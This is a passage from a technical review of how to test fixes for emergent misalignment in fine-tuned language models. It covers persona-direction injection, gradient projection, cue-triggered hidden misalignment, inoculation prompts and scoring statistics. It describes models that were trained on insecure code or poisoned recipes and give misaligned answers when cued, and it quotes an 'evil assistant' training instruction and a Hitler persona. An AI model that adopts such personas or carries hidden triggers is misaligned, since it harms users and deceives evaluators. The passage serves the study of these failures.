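The edited model needed no larger dose than the unedited model and responded slightly more strongly. When Nadaf searched the edited model for the persona direction again, about 97% of the new direction's squared length lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

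Nadaf did no training after the edit, so the behavior did not grow back. An edit of this kind was very unlikely to pass the test, because it changed only what six matrices write. The other layers still write along the persona direction, so a new search can find it. The injection adds the direction straight to the activations, which bypasses the edited matrices, and later layers read it with weights the edit didn't change.

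The dose test also didn't measure misbehavior, because nobody judged the edited model's answers. In a separate experiment on the original model, a dose of 0.15 made 0.3% of answers misaligned, and a dose of 0.30 made 45.4% misaligned. The doses in the dose test were 0.075 apart, so it could have missed a smaller difference between the models. Nadaf also gave the edited model a trigger prompt without any injection, but the paper contains conflicting results. M crossed the threshold according to the main text, but not according to a table.

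### What the dose test shows about gradient projection

Gradient projection is meant to preserve the original model's response to the direction, so a projected model passes the test if it becomes misaligned at the same dose as the original. In the two-weight model, adding d to the trait s raises the output by 0.5d before fine-tuning, 1.25d after ordinary training and 0.5d after gradient projection. A projected model that becomes misaligned at a smaller dose than the original probably relies on the feature more than the original did. If it takes a larger dose, the model may have lost something the projection was meant to preserve.

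Passing the test is evidence only about the injected direction. In the model with two copies of the unwanted feature, gradient projection kept w₁ at zero while w₂ grew to 1. Injecting s₁ alone has no effect, but a real input with the trait activates both copies and raises the output by 1.

The test also can't show how often the model activates the direction without an injection. To find out, the developer has to compare the activations of the original and projected models on ordinary prompts and sample their answers.

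### Use prompts that resemble the training data

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that several common remedies can hide misalignment that still appears when prompts contain cues from the training data. They asked the eight standard questions about topics unrelated to the training data, with and without such cues, and usually sampled 100 answers per question from each of several training runs.

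In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the data, contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

The table shows the results for insecure code. The coding cue was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string, and the educational cue said that the request was for a class.

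| Remedy | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Coding | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Coding | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train on 10,000 harmless chats afterward | GPT-4o | Coding | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Present the code as educational | GPT-4.1 | Educational | near 0% | 7.1% |
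| Present the code as educational | GPT-4o | Educational | not clearly reported | 0.3% |

Training on harmless chats afterward removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue, whereas mixing the data left a lot of it. Control models should be tested on the same prompts, because a cue might cause bad answers by itself. When GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code were given the educational cue, their misalignment stayed near zero, so the insecure code was responsible for the 7.1%.

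Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave to every training example and omits it when the model is in use. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterward, even a prompt describing the model as direct and honest could bring out misalignment. The same prompt had no such effect on the original model.

Dubiński and colleagues didn't test projection, so it's unknown whether it has the same weakness. It could, because GRASP blocks only one input direction per matrix, and training might link coding cues to the persona through another. GRASP's score of zero came from general questions, and repeating them with the coding cue would be an easy way to check. The finding that 100 harmless examples worked as well as CAFT may also depend on the choice of prompts.

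The right cues are hard to guess, but the model's activations can help. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice with the evil-assistant instruction. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training instruction.

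To predict which other prompts would elicit misalignment, they recorded the activation just before the model began its answer and compared it with the average activation on the training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the misalignment rate was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in a larger one. For similarity between the texts of the prompts, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. A developer could therefore rank many candidate prompts by activation similarity, which takes little compute, and sample answers only for the highest-ranked ones. This hasn't been tried after gradient projection, where the relevant activations might differ.

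A blocked model fails this step if a cue makes it misbehave much more often than the original model does with the same cue.

### Measure the task, general skills and refusals separately

A model can stop misbehaving because it has lost the ability to answer correctly at all. He, Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow planted hints toward wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, then tried to correct it. Gradient ascent, which trains against the bad examples, cut the share of correct answers that a hint could overturn from 71.9% to 0.6%. But the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly, down from 9.7% before the correction. With the best method, hints overturned 1.6% of correct answers, and the model answered 48.1% of the hinted questions correctly.

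The skill score should not depend on the judge's alignment score, although it did in Nadaf's financial-advice experiment. The developer should test general skills on tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning data and check that the model can still portray a villain on request.

Tests should count refusals of harmful requests separately from refusals of harmless ones. Excluding refusals from a misalignment rate also shrinks its sample. In the medical experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues calculated the 0.3% rate for ablation during use from the 716 coherent answers that weren't refusals, so it represents about two misaligned answers.

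### How many answers are enough

If a model gives bad answers at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 800 answers,

(1 − p)⁸⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/800 ≈ 0.37%

A model that gives no bad answers in 800 could still give them about 0.37% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, none of them bad.

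GRASP's 800 answers came from only eight questions, so the 0.37% limit applies to the average rate on those eight and is much weaker evidence about other questions. Suppose the eight were a random sample from a larger set, and the model always misbehaves on a fraction q of that set. The chance that the sample includes none of those questions is (1 − q)⁸, which is 5% when q is 31%.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If each question has m answers and two answers to the same question have correlation ρ, n answers are worth roughly

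n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 800 answers are worth about 73, and the limit rises to about 4%.

Adding questions therefore helps more than sampling more answers to the same questions. Nadaf used 83 questions, which lowers the 31% limit to 3.5%. The variety mattered because the misaligned model misbehaved on only 58 of them, and its rate of misbehavior per question ranged from zero to nearly half.

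Results also vary between training runs. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten GPT-4.1 models on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters when roleplaying. One model called itself Hitler even without the inoculation prompt, so the inoculation had failed. When given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the other nine called themselves Hitler 90% of the time and others never did. Even thousands of answers from one of these models would be weak evidence about the training method.

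### How the scoring rule changes the result

In the insecure-code experiment of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, the ordinary fine-tune had a misalignment rate of 59.1%, or 4.0% with incoherent answers left out. An invented set of 1,000 answers shows how both can be right:

| Answers | Total | Alignment score below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 400 | 16 |
| Incoherent | 600 | 575 |
| All | 1,000 | 591 |

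The raw rate of misaligned answers is 591/1,000, or 59.1%, and the rate among coherent answers is 16/400, or 4.0%. The 16 coherent misaligned answers are 1.6% of all 1,000 answers. If both rates used the same alignment scores, the filter must have excluded more than half of the real model's answers. Many of the excluded answers may have been code, which a coding model can easily produce in reply to a general question.

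Whether a remedy appears to work can depend on the choice of rule. After two passes, projecting the labeled direction out of the gradient had reduced the filtered rate by only 18% but the raw rate by 83%, because it had mostly prevented answers that the filter excludes. The rules are also named inconsistently. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call the raw rule the Betley protocol, while Nadaf attributes a rule with a coherence threshold of 50 to Betley and colleagues.

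Filtering can also mislead. When Nadaf raised the injected dose from 0.30 to 0.50, the misalignment rate fell from 45.4% to 5.4%, but the share of coherent answers also fell, from 98.1% to 4.7%, and 87% of the remaining coherent answers were misaligned. The lower misalignment rate therefore didn't show that the larger dose had made the model safer. Developers should report the raw rate, the filtered rate and the share of coherent answers together.

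Even when nearly every answer is coherent, the result also depends on which answers are included and how they are weighted. The 45.4% figure excludes answers about finance and weights every question equally. Including the finance answers and weighting every answer equally raises it to 58.3%.

The misalignment rate is also sensitive to the threshold. Nadaf's judge almost always gave scores in multiples of five, and more than four-fifths of the misaligned model's answers scored either 20 or 30. Of those, only the 20s counted as misaligned, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge could have changed the rate greatly. The average alignment score doesn't depend on a threshold and would have changed much less.
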